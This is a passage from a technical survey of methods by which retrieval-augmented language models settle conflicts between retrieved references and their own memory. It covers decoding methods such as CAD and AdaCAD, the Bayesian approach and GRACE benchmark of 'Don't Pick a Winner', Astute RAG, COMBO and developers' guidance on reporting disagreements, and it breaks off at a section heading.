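If the user wants the truth and the sources disagree, the system can choose an answer or report the disagreement. One reason to report it is that models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one from a document, as they did in the ClashEval tests. The user can't tell from the final answer alone that this has happened. If the system shows both answers, the user can check the date of the page, or may know something that the model doesn't.

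On the other hand, in many disagreements one side is clearly right, and reporting the disagreement makes the error seem more credible than it is. An overview saying that sources differ on whether glue belongs on pizza would be hardly better than the original. A reader who asks when Aspect won his prize gains nothing from hearing that an early draft had the wrong year. Some uses, such as filling in a database field, also allow only one value. A system that can settle conflicts reliably should usually just give the answer, and the dispute is largely about how reliable it must be before it does so.

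Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory, so that it didn't have to choose between them. Their training data included altered passages that supported a false answer, and irrelevant passages for which the model had to report that the passage contained no answer. The user or another program can then see when the two answers differ, but must still decide which one to use. Users face the same decision with products that show several models' answers side by side.

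Wang and colleagues propose that the model locate the disagreement and give one answer per source, which is more informative but harder for the model. The models they tested struggled to write distinct answers, and newer models still have trouble with this. Sun and colleagues tested models on two disagreeing passages, where a good response had to present both answers. When both passages were plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100, slightly below the much smaller OLMo2-13B at 60.9.

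For some conflicts, reporting the disagreement is the only honest option. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases for assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. The paper calls these notes memory, but the model reads them as text, so they are a kind of reference. In 193 cases, the user's preference depends on a circumstance that the question omits. In 121, the user's habits keep switching back and forth. In the other 227, sources disagree and nothing establishes which has authority. For example, one user's written insurance policy requires separate claims, but someone told the user that a joint claim is fine, and nothing shows whether that person had the authority to say so.

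Because no answer is correct, two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the notes. All five models tested averaged below 15 out of 20, even when given all the relevant notes. They recognized conflicts better than they acted on them, and every model was weakest at asking for missing information. In cases of changing habits, the models described the user's wavering accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness. But they then gave firm advice as if the wavering had stopped, and scored only 0.65 to 1.03 for appropriate confidence.

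Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as trusting the newest note, the majority or a preferred type of source. Each rule produces a definite answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. Majority voting tied in 28 percent of the cases it applied to, and the margin was one vote or less in 71.5 percent. In their alternative, the model works out what is uncertain before replying and chooses one of six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. This made confidence more appropriate in all three models tested, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies covered less of the relevant information and its overall score hardly changed.

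A system can't disclose a conflict that its search missed. When separate memory software extracted the notes from past conversations, the full conflict survived in 92 percent of cases with the best program, Letta, and 46 percent with the worst. TANGLE also can't measure whether a model hedges when the evidence is clear, because none of its conflicts can be settled from the notes.

### What developers ask of their models

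OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target, so current models may fall short of it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to try to avoid factual errors, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. These instructions favor disclosing a conflict when it could change what the user does, and allow a plain answer when the evidence is clear.

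Later revisions apply more directly to unreliable material. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The latest revision, in October 2026, organizes the guidance around five values, according to the company's announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). These values include "honesty and transparency" and "faithfulness to human intent", so a model that summarizes a flawed essay has to consider what the user wanted the summary for.

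Since October 2025, the Model Spec has allowed models, in some cases, to treat search results and other tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This provision concerns whose instructions a model should follow and doesn't make a web page's factual claims more credible.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, draws a similar line. It tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not orders, and to trust no information channel more than is warranted. It also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and they allow Claude to answer within a framework when the framework is clear from context, such as when explaining what a religious teaching means to believers. By the same reasoning, Claude can report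 that the student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher without asserting that he was one. Silently correcting the error would misstate what the essay says.

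## Deciding whether to believe the model or the reference

When the model and the reference disagree about a fact about the world that a user wants to know, a system that must give one answer has to estimate which is more likely to be right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat this as a decision under uncertainty. Their theory is a set of short results derived from Bayes' rule. They test it on their own benchmark and use it to build a system.

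### When to commit to an answer

Suppose a system scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its most probable answer has probability q of being right, giving that answer scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. This is positive only when q is above 1/2, so the system should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. An answer with a probability of 0.6 gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a probability of 0.4 loses 0.2.

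The threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the average score would be q − 9(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer is right, and the system should answer only when q is above 0.9. With any such penalty, the system needs calibrated confidence, meaning probabilities that match how often such answers are right, because knowing only that one candidate is more likely than another isn't enough to decide whether to answer.

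### What a fixed preference costs

Many systems have a built-in preference for either the reference or their own memory. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1, a system that always gives the reference's answer scores 2π − 1 on average, where π is the share of references that are right among those that contain an answer. A system that always answers from memory, and is right 60 percent of the time, scores 0.2 on average whatever π is.

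More complicated rules also give straight lines if they don't use π. A rule's average score is π times its score on right references plus (1 − π) times its score on wrong ones, and those two scores don't change with π. This assumes that deployments differ only in what fraction of references are right, not in what the right and wrong ones look like.

Someone who knew π could do better by choosing a rule to suit it. In this example, memory is the best choice when π is below 0.6, and the reference is best when π is above 0.6. Switching at that point gives a score that stays at 0.2 until π reaches 0.6 and then rises to 1, so its graph bends upward. Rules can also use evidence about each question. Each fixed rule's score plots as a straight line against π, and the best possible score at each π is the highest of these lines. This makes it convex, and no fixed rule can exceed it. A fixed rule may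 match it at one value of π but falls short wherever another rule would do better.

### Combining a prior with evidence

When the sources conflict, at most one of them is right. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that it is the reference and not the model's memory:

log [P(reference right | evidence) / P(memory right | evidence)] = log [P(reference right) / P(memory right)] + log [P(evidence | reference right) / P(evidence | memory right)]

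The first term on the right is the *prior*, which depends on how often each source is right when the two conflict in this deployment. The second term is the evidence about this particular question. Evidence counts only if it is more likely when one source is right than when the other is.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference is right three times as often as the model's memory when they conflict, so the prior odds are 3 to 1 for the reference. The model then gives the same answer from memory in six out of six attempts, which happens six times as often when memory is right as when the reference is right. The odds become 3 to 6, or 2 to 1 in favor of memory. If there is also a 10 percent chance that both sources are wrong, memory's answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, and the system should give it. If that chance is 40 percent, the probability is only 0.4, and the system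 should abstain.

If the reference is an official Nobel announcement, the prior odds that it is right might be 1,000 to 1. The same evidence from the model's memory would lower them to about 167 to 1, so the system should still correct the year of Aspect's prize, even if the model gets it wrong every time.

A system can also adjust a probability that it learned under a different prior. With logit p short for log [p / (1 − p)], the formula for a reference-based answer is:

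logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Here P is the original probability, π₀ is the share of right references in the data that produced it, and π is the share where the system now runs. Suppose a system trained on data where 25 percent of references were right gives such an answer a probability of 0.40, or odds of 2/3. In a deployment where 75 percent of references are right, the odds of a right reference rise from 1/3 to 3, a ninefold increase. The answer's odds also rise ninefold, from 2/3 to 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. The system should therefore give an answer that it should have withheld under the training conditions, even though the document is the same.

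The adjustment is exact only if the original probability was calibrated and the share of correct references is the only thing that has changed. If the errors in the new documents are subtler than those in the training data, 0.86 is too high.

### Changing the model's choice of words

Several methods settle conflicts while the model writes. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*, or CAD, which runs the model twice at each step, once with the reference and once without. It then scores each token as follows:

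score = (1 + a) × log P(token with the reference) − a × log P(token without it)

The weight a controls how strongly CAD favors tokens that the reference made more likely. At a = 0, the model writes as usual. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two possible answers, each one token long. Without the reference, the answer from memory has a probability of 0.8 and the answer from the reference has 0.2. With the reference in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. At a = 1, the formula squares each answer's probability with the reference, then divides by its probability without the reference. This gives 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2 for the answer from memory and 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8 for the answer from the reference. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.1 and 0.9.

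Shi and colleagues tested CAD on passages from Longpre and colleagues in which a false answer had replaced the true one, and LLaMA 30B's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The test counted the false answer as correct, so the result shows that CAD makes models more faithful to the passage, not more factual.

CAD can also do harm when the model's memory and the reference agree. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that CAD raised Llama 3 8B's score on altered passages from 48 to 78 percent but cut its score on ordinary TriviaQA questions from 86 to 40 percent. When the reference only confirms the model's answer, exaggerating its effect can push the model towards irrelevant tokens.

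AdaCAD changes the weight at each step according to how much the reference alters the model's predictions. It measures this change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and largest when they have no likely tokens in common. In the two-answer example, the divergence is about 0.086 with the natural logarithm, and using that as the weight gives the reference's answer a probability of 0.64 instead of CAD's 0.90. AdaCAD scored 62 percent on the altered passages, keeping about half of CAD's gain, and 82.5 percent on TriviaQA, avoiding most of CAD's loss.

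In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate conflicting tokens from harmless ones. Their method, COIECD, flags tokens whose probability with the reference is out of line with the model's uncertainty without the reference. At the weight used in their experiments, it applies context-aware decoding (CAD) to the flagged tokens and ordinary decoding to the rest. It still resolves every conflict it finds in favor of the reference.

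CAD's second run usually drops both the passage and the instruction to use it. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) replaces it with two separately weighted runs, one with an unrelated passage and one with the opposite instruction. Averaged over six models, this method gained 7.2 points on false passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, while CAD gained 7.8 on false passages and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. As before, answers on the false passages counted as correct when they matched the passage.

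*CK-PLUG*, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), can push in either direction. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If adding the reference makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats the step as a conflict and computes a new score:

score = α × log P(without the reference) + (1 − α) × log [P(with it) / P(without it)]

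CK-PLUG lets an operator set α anywhere from 0, which favors the reference, to 1, which leaves only memory. Varying α on altered passages moved Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio from 9.9 to 71.9 percent. CK-PLUG can also set α automatically by dividing the model's entropy with the reference by the sum of its entropies with and without it, so memory gets more weight when the reference leaves the model unsure. This automatic mode usually scored a point or two higher than ordinary RAG, for example 46.5 versus 45.2 percent for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

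Applied to the two-answer example, the methods give quite different results:

| Method | Weight | Probability of the reference's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | none | 0.60 |
| CAD | a = 1, fixed in advance | 0.90 |
| AdaCAD | a = 0.086, from the divergence | 0.64 |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | α = 0.57, from the two entropies | 0.49 |

### Detecting a conflict without settling it

The example doesn't specify which answer is true. Its probabilities would be the same whether the reference correctly updated the model's outdated memory or was a hoax that contradicted a correct memory. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the predictions made with and without the reference are, but it doesn't indicate which to prefer. It is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of predictions leaves it unchanged.

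Pham Van and Tran prove that if a measure is unrelated to which source is right, no rule based on it can settle conflicts better than the best rule that ignores it. If references are usually wrong when they conflict with memory, a rule that favors references more as the measure rises does worse at high values. Symmetry alone doesn't establish that the divergence is unrelated to the truth. Models might give up well-founded answers less readily, in which case a large divergence would tend to mean that memory was wrong, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

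A measure that treats the two sides differently might do better. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that CAD, AdaCAD and similar methods all multiply powers of the same two probabilities, and that they mostly push the result beyond what the model predicts with the reference. In the example, the reference's answer already leads by 0.6 to 0.4 in that prediction, so no positive value of a can bring memory's answer back. The paper's method compares the model's top probability when it has the reference with its top probability when it doesn't. If the model is more certain with the reference, the method amplifies the reference's influence. Otherwise, it blends the two predictions. In the example, the model is more certain without the reference, at 0.8 against 0.6, so memory would keep some influence.

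Jiang and colleagues tested four families of models on questions sorted by what each model knew. When the model's memory was right and the reference was wrong, earlier methods gave the right answer less than 6 percent of the time. The new method, which compares certainty, did so 16 to 33 percent of the time without losing accuracy elsewhere, so comparing certainty provides some evidence about which source is right. But the method still failed at least two-thirds of the time when only the model's memory was right, and it doesn't estimate how reliable the references are in general.

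### Testing the same question with four references

To find out whether the divergence really is uninformative, Pham Van and Tran needed to change the reference while keeping the question and the model's knowledge fixed. Their benchmark, *GRACE*, takes its questions from an existing collection and its references from Wikidata, where each fact links two items by a relation, such as a book and its author. Each question comes with four versions of the reference:

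- *clean*, with the correct facts;
- *broken*, with a fact needed for the answer removed;
- *wrong branch*, with the correct fact replaced by a false one;
- *competing*, with both the correct and the false fact.

In one example, an incorrect reference names Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*, which James Watson wrote. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. The main tests used 675 questions, which made 2,700 combinations of question and reference.

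The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The *plain reader* calls the model once, with a prompt that lets it use both the reference and its own knowledge, or abstain. GenRead ignores the reference and answers from text that the model writes itself.

| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
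| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods on correct references and among the lowest on wrong ones. If its score changes linearly with the share of correct references, it beats the plain reader only when more than about 79 percent of them are correct.

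Its weight did rise with conflict. At the first word of an answer, it averaged 0.069 higher with a false reference than with a true one for the same question. But among the false references, the weight averaged 0.375 when Llama could answer correctly without a reference and 0.367 when it couldn't, a difference well within the margin of error. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger open model, showed the same pattern. This supports the assumption behind the proof, at least for these questions.

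The damage was clearest on the 267 wrong-branch questions that Llama could answer correctly without a reference. The plain reader gave a wrong answer to 19.9 percent of them, CAD to 47.9 percent and AdaCAD to 69.7 percent. All three were right on only 11 to 13 percent, with the plain reader mostly abstaining and AdaCAD mostly repeating the false fact.

Pham Van and Tran blame the amplification, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect because CAD and AdaCAD used a different prompt from the plain reader. The plain reader's prompt stated that neither source was automatically authoritative and included a set reply for questions the model couldn't answer. Running AdaCAD's prompt with the weight set to zero would have separated the two effects. CAD's results also fit the explanation poorly, since CAD gave fewer wrong answers than AdaCAD even though its weight was 1 and AdaCAD's can't exceed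 0.69. AdaCAD's own results support the explanation better. Its score on false references fell from −38 in the third of cases with the lowest weights to −79 in the third with the highest, while the plain reader showed no clear trend on the same cases. But this pattern disappeared when Pham Van and Tran averaged the weight over the whole answer instead of taking it at the first word.

### Asking the model what it knows

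Pham Van and Tran's system gathers evidence about the model's knowledge by having the model write down what it knows in a separate step before answering. Simply permitting a model to use its knowledge achieves little once it has been shown a false fact. On wrong-branch questions that the models could answer without a reference, the plain reader was right 8 percent of the time with Qwen and 12 percent with Llama.

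1. The model sees the question and the reference and writes up to eight *knowledge notes*. Each is a short factual statement that confirms or contradicts a fact in the reference, adds one, or links the question to its answer.
2. The system repeats this step five more times with some randomness and counts how many of the six runs produced each note. When a question concerned the doctoral adviser of Richard Dawkins, for instance, all six runs named Niko Tinbergen, who is the right answer. Only one run produced the false claim that Tinbergen's own adviser was Karl von Frisch.
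3. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and useful. The system turns this into a phrase, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
4. The model reads the question, the unaltered reference and the notes, and reports what the reference says, what it knows itself, and its conclusion.
5. A *selector*, a second small trained model, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the reference-based candidates for the operator's value of π, then gives the best candidate if its probability is above 1/2 and abstains otherwise.

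The count in step 2 relies on a model's answers being more consistent across runs when it has learned a fact than when it is guessing. This fails when the model has learned something false. In another case, all six runs wrongly named the biologist John Maynard Smith as Dawkins's adviser, and nothing inside the system could catch the mistake.

The selector's adjustment is also incomplete because it changes only the probability of the reference's answer. In the earlier example, changing π raised that probability from 0.40 to 0.86. A conflicting answer from memory could then have a probability of at most 0.14. If it had 0.50 before the adjustment, it keeps 0.50, and the two add up to 1.36. The system will still choose the reference's answer here, but in general it gives memory's answer a higher probability than the formula allows.

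On GRACE, the full system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama. The best other method with Qwen, which has the model choose the most consistent of several sampled answers, scored 29.4. With Llama, the best other method was the plain reader, which scored 27.5. The largest gain was on false references, where Qwen scored −63.9 as a plain reader and 17.9 with the full system. Removing the notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, and presenting every note as confident lowered it by 7.1 and 9.3. The system took 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, compared with 0.07 for the plain reader.

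Pham Van and Tran then mixed clean and wrong-branch references in different proportions and set π to the true share of clean references each time. With Qwen, the system beat the best other method by 25.7 points when 10 percent of references were right and by 21.3 when half were. With Llama, the margins were 10.7 and 4.4. The margins for both models shrank to almost nothing as the share approached 100 percent, where the best policy is to follow the reference.

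GRACE favors this system in two ways. First, the system's trained parts learned from other questions built by the same procedure, but most of the competing methods did not. Second, many of the false facts are absurd, which makes them easier for a model to reject than plausible errors. George Washington is the false answer in 15 percent of the wrong-branch cases, and another reference names United Parcel Service as the owner of Barbie. Leaving out the George Washington cases hardly changed the overall scores, but other absurd facts remained.

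### Where the system failed

The theory requires a known prior, which an operator has to supply in practice. Pham Van and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified references, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones, and leave estimating it from unlabeled questions to future work. A rough guess may be good enough, since the total score on GRACE hardly changed between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5. But an extreme value can do harm, as the Qwen system did as badly on false references as the plain reader at π = 0.99. Using a single value for a whole search engine would also assign the same prior to a Nobel announcement and a joke on a forum.

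Even a good prior doesn't help if the model's memory is out of date. On 56 questions about organizations, such as who owns or runs a company, the Qwen system scored 16 points below the plain reader when the references were correct. It sometimes answered with an old fact from memory instead of the current one in the reference.

The system's probabilities were well calibrated on GRACE but not on ClashEval, whose references are web passages instead of lists of facts. Pham Van and Tran recorded their hypotheses and froze the system before running the ClashEval test. About 89 percent of its 10,942 cases had an altered document. With Llama, the selector gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18 percent of them were right. Setting π to the true share of unaltered documents barely reduced the error, because the prior formula corrects for a change in how many references are right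 but not for probabilities that were already wrong.

GenRead scored highest with Llama, at −9.5 against the system's −29.1 and the plain reader's −40.2. It ignored the documents and abstained on 62 percent of the questions, which works well when nine documents in ten are false. On the unaltered documents, it scored 54 points below the system. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, level with Astute RAG, which combines passages written by the model with retrieved ones. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, better than any of these methods. A system with calibrated probabilities that followed the commit rule would not average below zero, so the calibration failed badly.

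With Llama, the system was also too cautious about good documents. It scored 44.8 on the unaltered ones, while the plain reader scored 75.3, and raising π recovered little of the difference. Pham Van and Tran traced this to a fault in how the system extracted candidate answers. Llama often wrote the subject and the value together, such as a drug's name followed by its dose, and the system kept only the name.

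A second test used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law. Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60 percent of the time, so the notes had little useful knowledge to add. At π = 0.25, the system scored 2.0, while the plain reader, which reads the statutes directly, scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 improved the system's score to 8.8, as the theory predicts when memory is poor, but this was still below the plain reader's score. The Llama run provides little evidence about the method because the plain reader never began a reply with yes or no, and its answer is one of the selector's candidates.

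### Using the model's own confidence

A simpler approach is to ask how confident the model is in its own answer instead of training a selector. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term *situated faithfulness* for the ability to answer correctly whether the reference is right or wrong. They tested each question once with a correct reference and once with an incorrect one, then averaged the two accuracies. False references can't help with questions the model can't answer on its own, so the highest possible score is the average of 100 percent and the model's closed-book accuracy (its accuracy without a reference).

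One group of methods applies a fixed rule to a confidence estimate. The best of these rules keeps the answer the model gives without the reference if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold, and otherwise uses the reference's answer. On TriviaQA questions with false references, this rule raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 12 percent with ordinary RAG to 77 percent, but with correct references it lowered accuracy from 96 to 90 percent. Across all six datasets, the rule averaged 66.9 with this model, while a similar threshold on confidence in the reference's answer averaged 53.2. The models were apparently much better at judging their own knowledge than at judging a document.

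Other methods leave the decision to the model. In one version, the model reads a warning in the prompt that the reference may be wrong, then gives a final answer. In another, the model first gives separate answers from memory and from the reference, then reasons about which to believe. The table shows the average score over the six datasets.

| Model | Ordinary RAG | Confidence threshold | Separate answers, then reasoning |
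|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0 | 58.7 | 53.5 |

Reasoning worked best for the stronger models, and the threshold worked best for Llama. In one case, a document falsely described Richard Daley as mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Llama correctly recalled that two men of that name had been mayors of Chicago, but it accepted Philadelphia because it had no information about a Daley governing any other city. Huang and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of reasoning passages, one defending the right answer and one the wrong answer, so that it learned to prefer sound reasoning. Its score rose from 53.5 to 62.4.

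Some of the improvement over ordinary RAG probably comes from the instructions. The ordinary prompt told models to use the reference. Putting the question first and warning GPT-4o mini that the reference might be wrong raised its average from 51.7 to 68.9. One of the datasets also favors GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues used that model to find the dataset's mistaken Reddit posts, so mistakes that GPT-4o couldn't recognize were less likely to be included.

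Huang and colleagues' methods use the model's confidence as evidence but have no explicit prior. Their measure weights right and wrong references equally, which in effect assumes that π is 0.5, and it gives no credit for abstaining. For a search engine whose pages were right 90 percent of the time, losing 6 points of accuracy on correct references and gaining 65 on false ones would improve overall accuracy by only about 1 point. If nearly all pages were right, the same change would lower accuracy. An operator with labeled examples from the deployment could tune the confidence threshold on them, which would account for the prior implicitly.

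## Merging recalled and retrieved text into one answer

The methods in the previous section mostly choose between an answer from memory and one from the reference. Other methods have the model write a passage from memory and add it to the retrieved passages. The model can then compare them as it would any two documents and take part of its answer from each. These methods differ mainly in how they decide which facts to keep.

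### Early methods

Yu and colleagues introduced the basic idea in *Generate Rather than Retrieve* (2022). In their method, GenRead, a model writes passages that would help answer a question, then answers from those passages without searching for outside text.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding retrieved passages to the recalled ones. *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. A reader model called Fusion-in-Decoder processed each passage separately, then drew on all of them to write the answer. It had no explicit rule for choosing which facts to keep, and when passages conflicted, it tended to favor the recalled one. In one example, a retrieved passage correctly listed Rhona Mitra as Charlotte in the fourth season of *The Strain*, but the recalled passage named Alexandra Breckenridge, and the reader model answered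 with her name.

In *post-fusion*, the model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system then combines the results, keeping answers that enough passages lead to. A false passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG, a 2024 method, works this way. It is vulnerable when most of the passages are bad, and it struggles with questions that need facts from two passages because the model reads each one alone.

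Zhang and colleagues' own method, COMBO, pairs each recalled passage with a retrieved one that supports it. It assumes that retrieved passages are true but may be off topic, and that recalled passages are on topic but may be false. An answer that both support should therefore be right. COMBO's rule is a learned score for each pair:

compatibility = P(retrieved passage has the right evidence) × P(recalled passage has it too, given that the retrieved one does)

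The researchers had no labeled pairs, so they made labels by removing and swapping passages. If the reader answers correctly from ten retrieved passages but fails when one is missing, that passage must contain evidence it needs. If a recalled passage can take the missing one's place and restore the right answer, the two count as consistent. If the answer stays wrong even when the reader has both, they count as conflicting. Two small models learned the two probabilities from these labels. COMBO then matches recalled passages with retrieved ones to get the highest total score and gives the reader the best pairs first.

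On Natural Questions, COMBO answered 54.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 52.7 percent for simple merging, 46.7 percent for retrieved passages alone and 40.3 percent for recalled passages alone. Across three sets of single-step questions, it beat simple merging by an average of 1.3 points, while random pairing beat it by 0.4 points. COMBO gained nothing over simple merging on HotpotQA, where questions require several linked facts.

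COMBO also uses passage order as an implicit source label. The retrieved passage always comes second in its pair, so the reader can learn to trust the second passage when the two conflict. Shuffling the order lowered the score on Natural Questions by 1.5 points, more than removing any other component did. On the 1.6 percent of questions with the most conflict, COMBO scored 61.0, compared with 56.6 for simple merging and a slightly higher 61.8 for retrieved passages alone. The conflict measure counted only pairs in which the retrieved passage had the right answer and the recalled one didn't, so recalled passages could add little on those questions.

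### Astute RAG

COMBO needs trained scoring models and a trained reader. *ASTUTE RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses only prompts, so it works with commercial models whose parameters are private.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,042 questions twice, once from memory and once with ten passages from Google Search for each question. About 70 percent of the passages didn't contain the correct answer. On 19.2 percent of the questions, exactly one of the model's two answers was right. In those cases, the answer from memory was right 47.4 percent of the time and the answer with passages 52.6 percent. Always choosing the same source would therefore give the wrong answer in about half of these cases.

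Astute RAG works in five steps:

1. The model sees only the question and writes a passage from memory. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if it is unsure, and in the tests it produced a passage about 69 percent of the time. An operator can allow more than one.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each text as the model's own memory or external retrieval.
3. The model merges consistent texts into a short summary, puts conflicting ones in separate groups and drops irrelevant ones. Each summary keeps its source labels and passage numbers.
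4. For each group, the model proposes an answer and a confidence score based on how credible the texts are and how well they agree.
5. The model picks the answer it judges most accurate and best supported.

Steps 3 to 5 normally take a single call, so each question needs two calls. The method keeps a fact if the model's stated confidence in the fact's group is high. Agreement and source labels influence that confidence, but no formula combines them.

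When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote a passage that wrongly named Zachary Levi. In step 3, four retrieved passages supporting Jason Lee, the correct answer, formed one group, and the model's passage and one web page supporting Levi formed another. The model gave Lee's group a confidence score of 95 percent and Levi's group 25 percent, and chose Lee.

The table shows the percentage of the 1,042 questions each method answered correctly. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages lead to its answer, and Self-Route lets the model decide whether to use the passages.

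| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary RAG | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| GenRead plus retrieved passages | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| RobustRAG | 56.5 | 45.6 |
| Self-Route | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| InstructRAG | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 |

RobustRAG did badly with Gemini because the model often refused to answer. Astute RAG beat the next best method by 2.9 points with Claude and 1.6 with Gemini, or about 30 and 17 questions. The paper's text reports relative improvements of 6.85 and 4.13 percent, but the scores in its table give about 5 and 3 percent.

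Based on the published percentages, Claude's answers with and without passages were both right on 45.4 percent of the questions and both wrong on 35.4 percent. A method that always picked the right answer when either was right would therefore have scored 64.6 percent. Astute RAG picked the right answer in about 80 percent of the conflicts. It also solved some questions that Claude had got wrong both with and without passages, which a method that only picks between two finished answers cannot do.

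In a worst-case test, Claude answered questions from the RGB benchmark with five unhelpful passages per question. Ordinary RAG scored over 50 points lower than Claude without references. Astute RAG came close to the score without references, while the other methods remained far below it. The passages came from the part of RGB that tests resistance to noise, so they resembled the results of a failed search more than deliberate misinformation. If five web pages all gave the same false answer, step 3 would put them in one large, consistent group, and the model would have only its own passage to contradict them.

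Further tests with Gemini measured the effects of individual steps. Removing the source labels lowered the score by 0.6 points, or about six questions. When the model only wrote the passage from memory and filtered out irrelevant text, it scored 57.9, so the grouping and confidence scores added 1.3 points. The method seems to need a capable model. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, it scored 51.3, nearly the same as Self-Route's 51.2.

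A model acting as judge found that 95 percent of the confidence scores fit the texts behind them, but this doesn't make the scores calibrated. A confidence score of 95 percent can fit four consistent web pages even if such answers are right only 80 percent of the time.

### When neither source is enough

Most of those questions have short answers that a single source can supply. *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes questions that need one fact from the model's memory and another from the reference. One such question is how the iPhone 15's USB speed compares with the iPhone 13's, when the reference covers only the iPhone 15. The paper also covers questions where the reference is enough, where only the model's memory can help, and where neither has the answer and the model should refuse.

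To control the models' stored knowledge, the researchers trained ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen-7B on 800 paragraphs about older electronic products. They kept 900 paragraphs about newer products as references and mixed in distracting passages. The table shows accuracy in percent. The researchers also trained all three versions of ChatGLM on similar questions. The third version received every necessary paragraph in its input, so it could answer without stored knowledge of the products.

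| Where the answer is | ChatGLM without the older facts | ChatGLM trained on the older facts | ChatGLM with all facts in the input | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 68.3 | 61.7 | 72.7 | 81.7 |
| Part in each source | 52.1 | 53.6 | 72.1 | 35.7 |
| Memory | 16.7 | 35.0 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| Neither | 30.0 | 40.0 | not tested | 37.5 |

GPT-4's low scores in the second and third rows may have little to do with fusion. The researchers couldn't train it on the older facts and assumed that it already knew them. But it scored 8.3 percent on memory questions, close to the 10 percent that ChatGLM scored before any training, which suggests that it often didn't know them.

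An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the sources and added nothing irrelevant, so an accurate answer could still be incomplete. When the question needed both sources, only 7.1 percent of ChatGLM's answers were complete without training on the older facts, and 20.0 percent were complete with it. When the input contained all the facts, 42.1 percent were complete. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recalling facts, but the model also left out facts that were in its input.

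The training had limited success. Without references, ChatGLM answered 38.3 percent of questions about the older products and Qwen 43.3 percent. Having the models write out the remembered facts first might have helped, since reasoning before answering improved recall in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked for the final answer directly. Their test was also small, with 40 to 140 questions per case.

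### Reporting the conflict, or letting the reference win

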